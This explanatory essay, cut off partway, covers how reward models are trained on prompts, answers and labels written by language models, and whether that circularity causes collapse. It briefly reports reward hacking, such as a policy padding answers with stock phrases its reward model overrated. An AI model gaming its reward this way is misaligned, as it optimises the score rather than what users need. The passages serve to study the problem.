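# Reward models trained on prompts and answers written by language models: does the circularity matter?

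## How model-written prompts and answers come to train a reward model

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, a single number meant to predict which answers people would prefer. Developers use these scores to train chatbots because a language model trained only on web text just continues whatever passage it receives. In an example from Lambert (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Llama 3.1 405B is given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about an online gambling law and the Gregorian calendar.

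Nobody has a formula for a good answer, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these preferences to train a language model. Developers first teach the model to follow instructions, then collect comparisons and train a reward model on them. Finally, they adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model.

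People supplied all the comparisons used to train early reward models. Language models now do much of this work. They write the prompts and answers, and often decide which answer is better. This is circular, because models write the data used to train a reward model, which is then used to train models. Some researchers expect this to make the reward model worse. Others think model-written answers are the right data to train it on, and still others think the outcome depends on what enters the circle from outside.

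### Turning comparisons into scores

The unit of training data is the preference pair: one prompt, two answers, and a label that marks one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. The person or model that decides is the labeller. To get from labels to scores, the standard recipe uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If the reward model gives answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is

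$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0. Then $e^{2.0}$ is about 7.39 and $e^{1.0}$ is about 2.72, so the predicted preference for A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result, because the prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores.

Training adjusts the reward model so that the labels in the dataset become more probable. The quantity that training pushes down, the loss, is for each pair

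$$\text{loss}=-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

If the labeller chose A, the loss is 0.31, and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the labeller chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training pulls the scores towards each other. The strength of either effect equals the probability the reward model gave to the opposite verdict, which is 0.27 when the label says A and 0.73 when it says B. So if the reward model already ranked this pair correctly, a mistaken label moves it almost three times as hard as a correct one. The formula has no term for the labeller's identity, so a verdict from GPT-4 has the same effect as the same verdict from a crowdworker.

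To build a reward model, developers generally take an existing language model and, as Lambert describes, add a small layer that turns its internal representation of the text into one number. They usually make only one training pass through the preference pairs, to avoid overfitting. The reward model can then provide the reward for reinforcement learning or pick the best of several answers to the same prompt. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the preference pairs, but they depend just as much on the quality of those pairs.

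### Where a language model can enter

A language model can write the prompt, write the answers, label the pair, or supply the reward model's starting weights, the numbers that training then adjusts.

Reward models have been trained on model-written answers from the start. According to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic collected its earlier human-feedback data by having a model write two responses to each prompt and a crowdworker mark the better one. This is sensible, since the reward model will later have to score answers that also come from a model. The main changes since then have been in where the prompts and labels come from.

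*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) isolates the effect of the labels. It starts from a dataset of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, collected by the public comparison site Arena. The researchers kept the prompts and answers but replaced the votes with a model's labels, which gave them two datasets that differ only in the labeller. They built their reward models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models by swapping the word-predicting layer for a scoring layer. So even a reward model trained only on human labels starts with whatever the language model it was built from had learned.

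A circle can form when a model writes prompts, answers or labels that train a reward model, and the reward model's scores then train that same model or one of its successors. Starting weights alone do not create a circle, because they pass no new data from one model to another. The degree of circularity depends mostly on who or what labels the pairs. If people do, every label adds a human judgement, even where models wrote all the text. If a model labels them too, fresh human judgement enters only through the instructions given to that model.

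It also matters whether the data pass between models once or repeatedly. Often they pass only once, from one family of models to another. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used a reward model trained on 82,000 preference pairs, some of which contain prompts and answers written by models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Nvidia's reward model can pick up quirks in the DeepSeek models' writing, but its scores are not used to train those models.

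A developer can also sample answers from the policy being trained, or from a recent version of it. These answers are called on-policy, and all others are off-policy. Bai and colleagues used one model both to write the answer pairs and as the starting point for reinforcement learning. They suspected that this would work better because the reward model would have trained on answers like those it had to score, "at least during early phases of RL". As training changes the policy, its old answers become off-policy, so a developer who wants to stay on-policy has to generate new ones.

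That process can be repeated in rounds, each a cycle of generating data, labelling or scoring them, and retraining. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) stresses that most work on synthetic data uses a stronger outside model in a single round, whereas model collapse, the loss of rare content and then of quality, concerns later generations of models that learn from their own output. Evidence about one arrangement does not necessarily apply to the other.

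### Prompts from a model

The modern way of mass-producing prompts goes back to *Self-Instruct*, in which Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) tried to teach OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow instructions with very little human writing. They and their labmates wrote 175 tasks. At each step they showed GPT-3 eight tasks as examples, six written by people and two it had written earlier, and had it write new ones. They added a new task to the pool only if its wording did not overlap too much with any task already there (a score below 0.7 on ROUGE-L, a standard overlap measure). GPT-3 then wrote inputs and answers for each task, and simple rules removed duplicates and malformed items.

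The pool grew to 52,445 instructions. One of the researchers checked a sample of 200 and found that GPT-3 had described a valid task in 92% of them but given a correct and acceptable answer in only 58%. Training GPT-3 on this data still raised its score on a benchmark of unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT model that OpenAI had trained with private user data and human annotations. *Self-Instruct* involved no reward model, but it shows how a model can generate tens of thousands of prompts from 175 human-written examples.

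*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) generated prompts without examples. A chat model receives every conversation wrapped in fixed markers, one of which opens the user's turn. The researchers gave Llama-3-Instruct that marker and nothing after it. Because the model works by predicting what comes next, it wrote a plausible user message. They then added the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model wrote an answer. Repeating this produced 4 million prompts with answers.

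It is not settled why this works, but Xu and colleagues conjecture that the model retains an implicit memory of the instructions it was trained on. If so, the prompts *Magpie* samples would be an approximate copy of Meta's private data. To make preference pairs, they draw several answers to a prompt from the same model and score them with an existing reward model. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one, so one reward model's scores determine the training labels for the next model. Part of the quality control was also circular, because Llama-3-8B-Instruct rated the quality and difficulty of prompts that it and a larger model in the same family had written.

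### Labels from a model

*Constitutional AI* introduced the use of a model as the labeller. Bai and colleagues wanted to train an assistant to decline harmful requests and explain why, without any human labels for harm. They replaced those labels with 16 written principles, such as an instruction to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give.

The researchers began with 42,496 prompts in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers, and had a model write 140,335 similar ones. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to the principles, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten versions. This fine-tuned model then produced two answers to each prompt. A separate language model read both answers alongside a randomly drawn principle and picked one in a multiple-choice format. The researchers trained a single reward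 model on these 182,831 machine-labelled comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so the circularity applied only to harmlessness.

The labels were probabilities. When the labelling model wrote out its reasoning before choosing, every label was close to 0% or 100%, and the policy learned to give more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues therefore restricted these probabilities to the range from 40% to 60%. A 60% label corresponds to a score gap of about 0.4 under the Bradley–Terry formula, so the cap kept the reward model from learning large score differences from overconfident labels.

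Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to assistants trained on human harm labels. But with too much training, the policy began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts. The reward model evidently scored such phrases highly. Reward models trained on human labels have comparable weaknesses, so this behavior alone isn't evidence against the machine labels.

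A year later, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) brought the method to open-source developers at scale with *UltraFeedback*. They gathered 63,967 prompts from six existing datasets, some of them already machine-written. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to small open models, and collected one answer from each. GPT-4 then read the four answers together, sometimes including its own, and scored each from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason for every score. This produced about 340,000 preference pairs.

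If all the good answers in a dataset come from one model and all the bad ones from another, a reward model can learn to recognise which model wrote an answer without learning anything about quality. Cui and colleagues therefore included strong and weak models from the same series in their pool, so that one style of writing would appear at several levels of quality.

UltraRM is a reward model built on Meta's LLaMA2-13B and tested on four datasets of human preferences, where guessing would score 50%. When trained only on GPT-4's labels, it matched human preferences 66.8% of the time on average, compared with 60.1% for the best open rival with results on all four. Adding human preference data to its training raised the average to 71.0%. Almost all of that gain came on the three test sets whose training data had been included. On the fourth, which UltraRM had never trained on, accuracy went from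 65.1% to 65.2%.

### Pairs written to fit a label

In both of these pipelines, a labeller judges the answers after they are written. *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reverses the order. A model writes one answer, and the researchers decide in advance whether a second answer will be labelled better or worse. The model then rewrites its first answer to fit that label on named points such as accuracy or coverage, so no labeller has to compare the two.

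Shen and colleagues work out what each order costs. They ask how much more often a given labelled pair turns up in the synthetic data than it would in clean human-labelled data. A ratio of 1 means no bias. When a labelling model gets a clear-cut pair wrong, the ratio becomes enormous, because careful people would almost never give that label. Fixing the label beforehand removes this term and leaves another one,

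$$\frac{\Pr(\text{second answer}\mid\text{prompt, first answer, label, instruction})}{\Pr(\text{second answer}\mid\text{prompt})}$$

which compares how likely the second answer is under the rewriting instruction with how likely it is in ordinary use. An answer that a model has spoiled on request may look like nothing the policy would ever produce. *RMBoost* accepts this distribution shift, a difference between the answers in training and those the reward model must later score, in exchange for fewer wrong labels. In tests on three datasets with four different starting models, the exchange paid off: the resulting reward models predicted preferences more accurately than those from rival synthetic methods.

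The argument assumes that a model told to write a worse answer will do so, and in a way that is useful for training. *Nemotron-Cascade* gives some reason to doubt this. It reports that asking strong models for subtly wrong answers failed. Usable bad answers came instead from having a DeepSeek model rewrite the prompt so that it went off topic. A strong model's reply to the altered prompt reads well but answers the wrong question. Pairing it with a weaker model's on-topic reply teaches the reward model not to prefer an answer just because it is well written.

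### One model in nearly every role

By 2024 Anthropic was using a single model, its assistant Claude, in every role except that of the reward model. Willison (2024) quotes Anthropic's account of how it trained Claude's character. Claude wrote messages a user might send, wrote several replies to each in line with a list of character traits, and ranked the replies by how well they fitted the traits. Anthropic then trained a reward model on the resulting data. In January 2026 Anthropic described a broader version of this practice, in which Claude uses the company's written constitution to produce conversations, responses and rankings of responses. Anthropic can use all of these to train future versions of Claude.

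Anthropic gives few details. A published method called SynPO, from Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*, allows a closer look. Each of its rounds runs as follows:

1. A program draws three keywords from one paragraph of web text, say "yeast", "altitude" and "oven". The model, which has had prior training in turning keywords into prompts, writes a question around them. This yields 50,000 prompts per round.
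2. The original model, as it stood before the first round, answers each prompt. This first answer is the rejected one.
3. The current policy answers too, and a second copy of the model, trained as an "improver", revises that answer. The improved version is the chosen one.
4. A small scoring model discards pairs in which the two answers score about the same.
5. The researchers train the original model afresh on all the pairs collected so far, and the result is the policy for the next round.

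They train the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, though pairs of this kind could train one. After four rounds, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares its answers with those of a GPT-4 model, had risen from 6.6% to 34.0%. On Arena-Hard, a harder test, its score peaked at 24.1% in the third round and fell to 22.8% in the fourth.

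SynPO is only partly self-improvement, as Dong and colleagues present it, because it also relies on outside information, meaning anything that enters the cycle from beyond the models in it. Dong and colleagues trained the improver on 18,000 answers by GPT-4 Turbo, a far stronger model, and retrained it on them in every round. The keywords came from the web, and the scoring model was trained elsewhere. It is quite possible that SynPO's gains come mostly from GPT-4 Turbo's answers and only a little from the cycle itself.

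### The points in dispute

*LLM See, LLM Do* (Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues, 2024) uses the phrase "LLM circularity" for the influence that language models have on one another through the data they generate. Theக term is not limited to reward models. Shimabucoro and colleagues fine-tuned student models on answers written by teacher models, then had the students judge pairs of answers. Fine-tuning raised the students' agreement with their teachers' verdicts by as much as 13.2%. A model used as a labeller can therefore pick up preferences from data that contain no preference labels.

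Few developers propose going back to human-written data. Lambert reports in *Synthetic Data & Distillation* that synthetic data have largely replaced it for instruction-following examples, where models now write better answers than most people can at scale. Academic studies find that synthetic preference data perform about as well as human preference data, yet the leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive advantage.

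The disagreement is partly about whether prompts generated from 175 seeds, or from what a single model learned in training, cover less than what people really ask, and whether a reward model trained on them fails on the requests they miss. It is also about generator habits, the recurring features of one model's writing that have no bearing on quality. Cui and colleagues mixed 17 models to keep style and quality apart. A pipeline in which one model writes everything lacks that protection, so its reward model may learn to score those habits.

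*A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) reports that developers are moving towards training models on synthetic data and then using those models to generate the next batch, while most measures of data quality still describe a single batch. A small error in one round might disappear in the next, or the next reward model might learn it as a preference and pass it on.

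## The view that the circle degrades the reward model

People who expect the circle to do harm usually start from model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) asked what would happen to later GPT models once earlier ones had written most of the text on the web. They found that each generation loses some of the rare material in the original data, and later generations drift towards a narrow and often wrong picture of it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) traces collapse in both image and language models to a model's repeated training on its own output.

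If model-written prompts and answers narrow in this way, a reward model trained on them covers less and less of what people will ask the policy. The collapse research does not establish this, because it is about models that generate text, and a reward model only scores text. The pessimists need a further argument about the contrasts between answers to extend that research to reward models.

### How rare content disappears

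Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three sources of error. The first is sampling error, which occurs because a finite sample leaves things out, and it is enough to cause collapse on its own. The second is that a model may be too simple for its data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two humps. The third is that the training procedure may miss the best fit even with unlimited data. Each generation learns its predecessor's mistakes, so the errors can compound.

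Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 comes from a carer who wants to crush tablets for someone who cannot swallow them. A generator that has learned the true mix of prompts perfectly writes 1,000 new ones. The chance that none of them is about crushing tablets is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{1000}\right)^{1000}\approx 0.368$$

or about 37%. If that happens, the next generator, trained perfectly on those 1,000 prompts, gives the tablet question a probability of zero and never writes one.

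A sample can also contain two or three tablet questions by chance, and the average stays at one in every round. But a high count can fall again, while a count of zero stays at zero until someone adds outside data. The chance that the question has disappeared is 53% after two rounds, 73% after five and 84% after ten. Shumailov and colleagues prove that eventually only one kind of prompt remains, and the tablet question has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being that one. They prove a similar result for bell curves, whose spread shrinks to zero.

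These proofs assume a fixed sample size and no data except the previous generation's output. Developers often keep their older data, which slows or stops the loss. They also use larger samples. SynPO generates 50,000 prompts per round, so the tablet question would appear about 50 times. The 37% chance of loss would then apply to a request that appears in one prompt in 50,000. A larger sample therefore protects more of the rare requests, but the rarest can still be lost.

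In their language-model experiment, Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and a collection of Wikipedia text. They cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), had the model continue each block for another 64, and fine-tuned the next model on the continuations. A model without errors would have reproduced the original text. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model better predicts real text it has not trained on. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34.

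Shumailov and colleagues found that models trained only on generated text still learned part of the task, and put the loss in performance at "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". When they kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, the damage was minor. Without that data, more of the generated text was made up of sequences to which the original model assigned high probability, and a small part was text the original model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

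Their use of beam search to generate text probably isn't the main cause of the degradation, at least in models this small. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation and so discards rare ones. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, ran a very similar experiment and also tried random sampling, which brought only a marginal improvement over ten rounds for a single model retrained on its own output.

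### Collapse among models that learn from one another

Preference data often come from several models, so the case of a single model trained only on its own output doesn't represent them well. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) analyze the general case in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* They draw each model as a point, with an arrow from model A to model B if B trains on A's output. A point with no incoming arrows is a stable source, which can be human data or a model that nobody retrains.

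They divide each model's error by the error it would have had after training on the same amount of natural data. If this ratio grows without limit over the rounds, the model has collapsed. By their condition, a model collapses if and only if it learns, directly or through other models, from a model that no stable source reaches.

This means that if three models learn only from one another, they collapse, and so does a fourth that trains on human data plus the output of one of the three, even if most of its data are human. In simulations, Wu and colleagues began with a network in which every model's data could be traced back to a stable source, and the error ratios stayed below 5 for 50 rounds. They then added one connection, so that a previously frozen model learned from one of its own students. The ratios passed 10 within a few rounds, and the largest passed 80 by round 50, although another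 model in the network was still receiving human data.

Wu and colleagues prove their condition for linear regression and for a wider class of methods that includes logistic regression. The proofs do not cover image generators, but those trained on handwritten digits and small photographs showed the same pattern. None of these was a reward model, but a Bradley–Terry reward model with fixed features is a logistic regression that predicts the label from the difference between two answers. If each such reward model labelled pairs for the next, drawing each label at random from its own predicted probabilities, the theorem would seem to apply to the chain. In practice, developers usually retrain the whole network, and labels are not always drawn at random. *Magpie*, for instance, labels the highest-scoring answer as chosen.

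By the same condition, much current practice would avoid collapse. A frozen labeller such as GPT-4 is a stable source, so it passes on its own mistakes but they do not grow from round to round. Nvidia's use of DeepSeek's output runs in one direction and would not collapse by this definition either. Anthropic's practice of having Claude write and rank data for later versions of Claude looks more like a loop. It may still have a stable source, depending on what else goes into the training and perhaps on whether a written constitution can count as one. The theorem does not resolve that question, because a constitution is a set of instructions rather than a sample of data.

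Hodel and West give a reason to worry about pipelines in which one model does nearly everything. They divided a fixed amount of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. In each round they pooled what the copies wrote, shuffled it and shared it out again. A single model had the best average perplexity only over the first two or three rounds, depending on the model family. Over ten rounds, four models did best. With a larger model, of 350 million parameters, the single model collapsed more severely, and 16 models did best over ten rounds. Replacing 10% of the generated text with real text helped, mostly in the single-model case, but using several models was still better. A developer who compared these arrangements after one or two rounds would therefore pick the single model, which later deteriorates fastest.

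All of these language models are tiny by current standards. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, found a related effect in much stronger ones, including GPT-5.2, without retraining them. They had a model answer a question from a set of web articles, expanded one or more of its answers into new articles, added these to its sources and asked again. In 1,216 of 1,528 simulations, or 79.6%, the model eventually gave essentially the same response every time. Asked for the best streamers on the video site Twitch, GPT-5.2 at first gave ten different answers. Five rounds later, all ten answers named the same streamers. When Druck and Smith added no self-written articles, the answers did not collapse.

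In one of the experiments, the share of answer pairs that were paraphrases of each other rose from 22% to 89%. If the two answers in a preference pair are paraphrases, a labeller has almost nothing to choose between. The experiment involved looking up articles, not training a model, so it does not show that a model's weights would degrade.

### From missing text to missing contrasts

The argument about reward models is easiest to follow with a simple one. Suppose it describes every answer by a list of features $f$, such as how clear the answer is, and multiplies each feature by a weight. The score is the sum, $r = w\cdot f$. The Bradley–Terry formula then becomes

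$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot(f_A-f_B)}}$$

The probability of the labels depends on the features only through the difference $f_A-f_B$. If a feature has the same value in both answers of every pair, its weight is always multiplied by zero and has no effect on that probability. The data therefore contain no information about the weight, and more pairs of the same kind would add none.

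In the tablet example, a good answer warns against crushing a slow-release tablet because that can release the whole dose at once. Suppose a reward model uses two features. One is clarity, on a scale from 0 to 5, and the other is 1 if the answer contains this warning and 0 if it doesn't. If the generator never writes the warning and training gives clarity a weight of 1, the model predicts that an answer with clarity 3 beats one with clarity 2 with a probability of 73%, whatever the weight on the warning.

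During reinforcement learning, the policy happens to write an answer that has clarity 2 and includes the warning. Does the reward model score it higher than an answer with clarity 3 and no warning?

| Weight on the warning | Score with the warning | Score without it | Predicted chance that people prefer the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −3 | 3 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 27% |
| +5 | 7 | 3 | 98% |

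All three reward models fit the training data equally well. The same is true if every answer contains the warning, because its effect cancels out then too. If the warning appears only in answers that are longer by a fixed amount, the data determine the combined effect of length and warning but not how much each contributes.

The contrast can disappear if the tablet question drops out of the prompts, as in the sampling calculation, or if the question remains but the answers to it become alike.

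This also holds beyond the toy example. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) gives the classical result that one can recover the scores of a fixed set of items, up to a shared constant, only if a chain of comparisons connects them all. *ResponseRank* (2025) extends this to reward models, where scores are comparable only between answers or features connected by similar training comparisons.

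Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a guarantee on the accuracy of a linear reward model, but it counts errors only in the directions in which the paired answers differ. They also prove that, for some problems, a policy that maximises the fitted reward falls short of the best one by a fixed amount, however many comparisons are used. A cautious method, which marks down answers that the data cover poorly, approaches the best policy under the same conditions. Such caution would stop the policy from exploiting an arbitrary weight of +5, but it would not show whether people want the warning.

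A rare contrast is a milder problem than an absent one. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) note that in direct preference optimisation, if all the candidate answers to a prompt are near-duplicates, some directions cannot be learned "no matter how many comparisons we collect". When the answers do differ, they prove upper and lower limits on how far the trained policy falls short. Both limits depend on the number of pairs and on how much the paired answers vary in the directions that matter. If one pair in 1,000 shows the warning on one side only, a dataset of 50,000 pairs has about 50 that are useful for learning its weight.

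Han and colleagues also simulated different ways of choosing pairs. Drawing answers according to how likely the model was to write them worked badly, and in one simulation more labels hardly helped. They recommend generating many answers and choosing the most informative pairs for labelling. This counts against the view that the circle degrades the reward model, because every answer in their scheme still comes from a model, though the scheme can't supply a warning that the model never writes.

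In the linear example, training doesn't change the undetermined weight, so it keeps its starting value. In a full-sized reward model, the starting weights and chance play a similar part in settling what the data leave undetermined. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, and built five reward models from each. On familiar data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, their picks differed more than half the time, both on summaries and on chatbot answers.

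*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) comes closer to the linear case. It describes ten scoring layers on top of one frozen language model, all trained on the same set of about 50,000 pairs. Their scores still differed by more than a constant.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference labels for these two tasks, so gaps of this kind can arise without machine labelling. Their result supports the mechanism but does not show that model-written data widen the gaps, which is the claim the pessimists most need to establish.

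### Ranking without reproducing

The main objection to this argument is that a reward model has an easier job than a generator, because it has to rank texts rather than reproduce them. Shumailov and colleagues showed that a damaged model writes badly about church towers, but they did not test whether it could still tell a passage about architecture from one about jackrabbits. Developers can also build every new reward model from the same undamaged language model, trained on plenty of text about medicines, so that only the preference data carry any loss from one round to the next.

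The pessimists reply that a reward model can rank answers only by differences it has seen in training. Its starting weights may well represent the difference between an answer with a warning and one without, but they needn't encode which one people prefer.

This reply is weaker than the algebra makes it look, because it depends on what counts as a feature. The example gave the tablet warning its own feature. A language model might instead represent it as one case of warning about a danger, and in thousands of pairs on other subjects, one answer may give such a warning while the other doesn't. The data would then determine a weight for danger warnings, and the reward model would apply it to tablets too. Reward models would be useless if they could not generalise like this.

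But the borrowed weight may be wrong for this case. Labellers may dislike needless warnings in answers about recipes or spreadsheets. A reward model that has learned this would mark down the one answer a pharmacist would approve of, and no pair in the dataset would reveal the mistake. Accuracy on pairs held back from training, the usual check, would not reveal it either, because those pairs come from the same generators and lack the same contrast. The main question is how often borrowed weights are wrong, and experiments on generators cannot settle it.

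If the reward model's scores do go wrong, further rounds could make them worse. Suppose the early data contained a few tablet warnings, but the reward model scores them low. Reinforcement learning then teaches the policy to leave them out. When that policy writes the answers for the next round, neither answer in a pair has the warning, so the contrast is gone. If the reward model scores warnings too high, every answer ends up with one, and the contrast also disappears.

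This last step is inference, because none of the collapse experiments described here followed the contrasts in a preference dataset from round to round. The nearest evidence comes from *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), which reports that a model inventing training tasks for another model settles on a narrow band of problems that satisfy the reward. The survey also describes whether such loops improve or degrade as "the field's most contested empirical question".

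There is also evidence against an inevitable decline. *The Anti-Ouroboros Effect* (2025) describes a feared spiral in which worse output leads to worse human feedback, which leads to worse models. In the paper's experiment, a simple automatic quality filter was enough to reverse the collapse of a modern language model. The pessimists can accept that result, because a filter only removes text. It can keep bad answers from accumulating, but it can't restore a warning that no answer contains or a question that has dropped out of the prompts.

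## The view that reward models should be trained on model-written answers

The opposite view is that a reward model should be trained on model-written answers rather than human-written ones, ideally answers from the policy it will steer. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only answers sampled from the current policy, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* It never has to score human-written text.

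This argument applies to answers but not to prompts, because a chatbot's users write the prompts themselves. It also doesn't settle who should label the pairs.

### Where the errors count

Take a single prompt, and sort the possible answers into types. Let $q(y)$ be the share of training answers that belong to type $y$, $\pi(y)$ the share of the policy's answers that do, and $e(y)$ how often the reward model misjudges that type. What matters for reinforcement learning is the error rate averaged over the policy's answers, which equals a weighted average over the training data:

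$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,e(y)=\sum_y q(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}\,e(y)$$

The weight on each error is the policy's probability of giving that answer divided by the answer's probability in the training data. Suppose 2% of the training answers are tables, but tables score well during reinforcement learning and the policy comes to use them in 40% of its answers. An error on a table then has a weight of 20.

| Answer type | Share of training data | Share of policy's answers | Weight | Error rate |
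|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 2% | 40% | 20 | 25% |
| Everything else | 98% | 60% | 0.61 | 5% |

With these made-up error rates, the reward model is wrong on 5.4% of the training answers (0.02 × 25% + 0.98 × 5%) but on 13% of the policy's answers (0.40 × 25% + 0.60 × 5%). A developer who tests it on data held back from training will measure only the 5.4% error rate.

The mismatch is larger for preference pairs, because the two answers' ratios multiply. If the answers in a pair are independent, both contain tables in 0.04% of the training pairs but in 16% of pairs drawn from the policy, a ratio of 400. In a dataset of 50,000 training pairs, only about 20 would have tables in both answers.

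Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use this product of ratios to show that more data of the old kind may not help. A reward model generally can't reproduce human preferences exactly, so training finds the best fit for the answers in the dataset. That fit is usually not the best one for the answers the policy writes later, even with unlimited data. This problem would disappear only if the reward model were flexible enough to match human preferences perfectly and the data covered every kind of answer.

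The obvious remedy is to sample new answers from the current policy and label them, which is slow and expensive if people do the labelling. Ackermann and colleagues tested a cheaper method, in which they paused reinforcement learning at intervals and retrained the reward model on the original pairs, weighting each pair by its ratio. They used a larger reward model in place of human labellers. For a 1-billion-parameter policy that summarises Reddit posts, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% under the standard method to 73.6%.

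This supports the theory less than it seems to, because the researchers also changed the penalty that keeps the policy close to an earlier version of itself. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, so about two thirds of the gain came from the penalty rather than the reward model. The reweighting was also heavily damped. The ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so raw weights vary enormously. To reduce that variation, the researchers raised each weight to the power of 0.001, which would turn a weight of 400 into 1.006. The arithmetic about where errors count still holds, but reweighting old data is a poor substitute for new answers because it can't supply what the old data lack, such as answers containing tables.

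The formula also suggests a reply to the pessimists' example of the missing tablet warning. If the policy never writes the warning, answers containing it have a weight of zero, and the reward model's errors on them do no harm during training because it never has to score them. Once the policy starts to write the warning occasionally, fresh samples will include answers with and without it, so the data will again contain that contrast.

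I think this reply is only half right.

It depends on the developer sampling again at the right time and the labeller knowing that the warning is correct. The measure can also miss mistakes. If an early scoring mistake teaches the policy to drop the warning, the weight on that mistake falls to zero and the average error improves, even though users go without the warning.

A reward model also has to distinguish between the policy's own answers. Razin and colleagues prove that if its scores hardly vary across the answers a policy is likely to write, reinforcement learning is slow, however accurate the ranking. The minimum time for a given improvement scales as the variance of the scores to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance a thousandfold makes that minimum ten times longer. A reward model trained on pairs that set a person's answer against a model's might score every human answer near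 0.9 and every model answer near 0.1. It would do very well on its own test set, but the policy's answers would all get similar scores, leaving it almost nothing to learn from. The variance also depends on the policy, so the same reward model can separate one policy's answers well and another's badly.

### The best and worst of 64 answers

Two experiments from 2024 trained reward models on model-written answers, using models that are now far out of date. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) used half of a human preference dataset to train a base model that reads two answers side by side and picks one. For each new prompt, they sampled 64 answers from the policy and ran a knockout tournament with the base model as judge. The overall winner and the overall loser became a new preference pair. They then trained the final reward model on equal numbers of human and new pairs.

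Pace and colleagues give two reasons why the new labels should help, even though they contain only what the base model had already learned. First, the new answers come from the policy, which was orders of magnitude more likely to write them than the answers in the human dataset. Second, the best and worst of 64 answers usually differ a lot, so the base model seldom gets their order wrong.

The researchers tested this on Reddit summaries by varying how they chose the pairs. The win rate in the table is how often the answer each reward model scored highest out of 64 beat an ordinary answer from the same policy. A separate model trained on held-out human preferences judged each comparison.

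| Added to the human pairs | Accuracy on held-out human pairs | Win rate of the picked answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Two random answers | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Best answer and a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Best answer and worst answer | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Pairs of the best and worst answers improved the reward model at least as much as adding the other half of the human dataset did. Pairs of random answers made it slightly worse, although they came from the same policy. So on-policy answers are not enough without reliable labels.

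Pace and colleagues also prove that if the base model's predicted preference is never off by more than $\epsilon$, the label on a best-and-worst pair is correct with a probability of at least $1-2\epsilon$, given enough samples. For $\epsilon=0.1$, that is at least 80%. But this error limit has to hold for every possible pair, and the pessimists' main objection is that a reward model can be badly wrong about particular kinds of answer. A tournament among 64 answers will also tend to favour any that the base model overrates, though the researchers looked for signs of this and found none with up to 64 samples.

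When they repeated the procedure with answers from the newly trained policy, the gains in accuracy on human test pairs shrank, but the answers the reward model picked kept getting better. They attribute the smaller gains to the test pairs, which are off-policy and so no longer resemble the answers the reward model has to score. Human pairs still made up half the training data in every round, so the experiment can't show what would happen in a closed loop.

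### Labels built into the pairs

In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) trained a judge without any human preference labels. The judge is a language model that reads two answers, writes out its reasoning and picks the better one. Such a judge can label pairs in place of a reward model.

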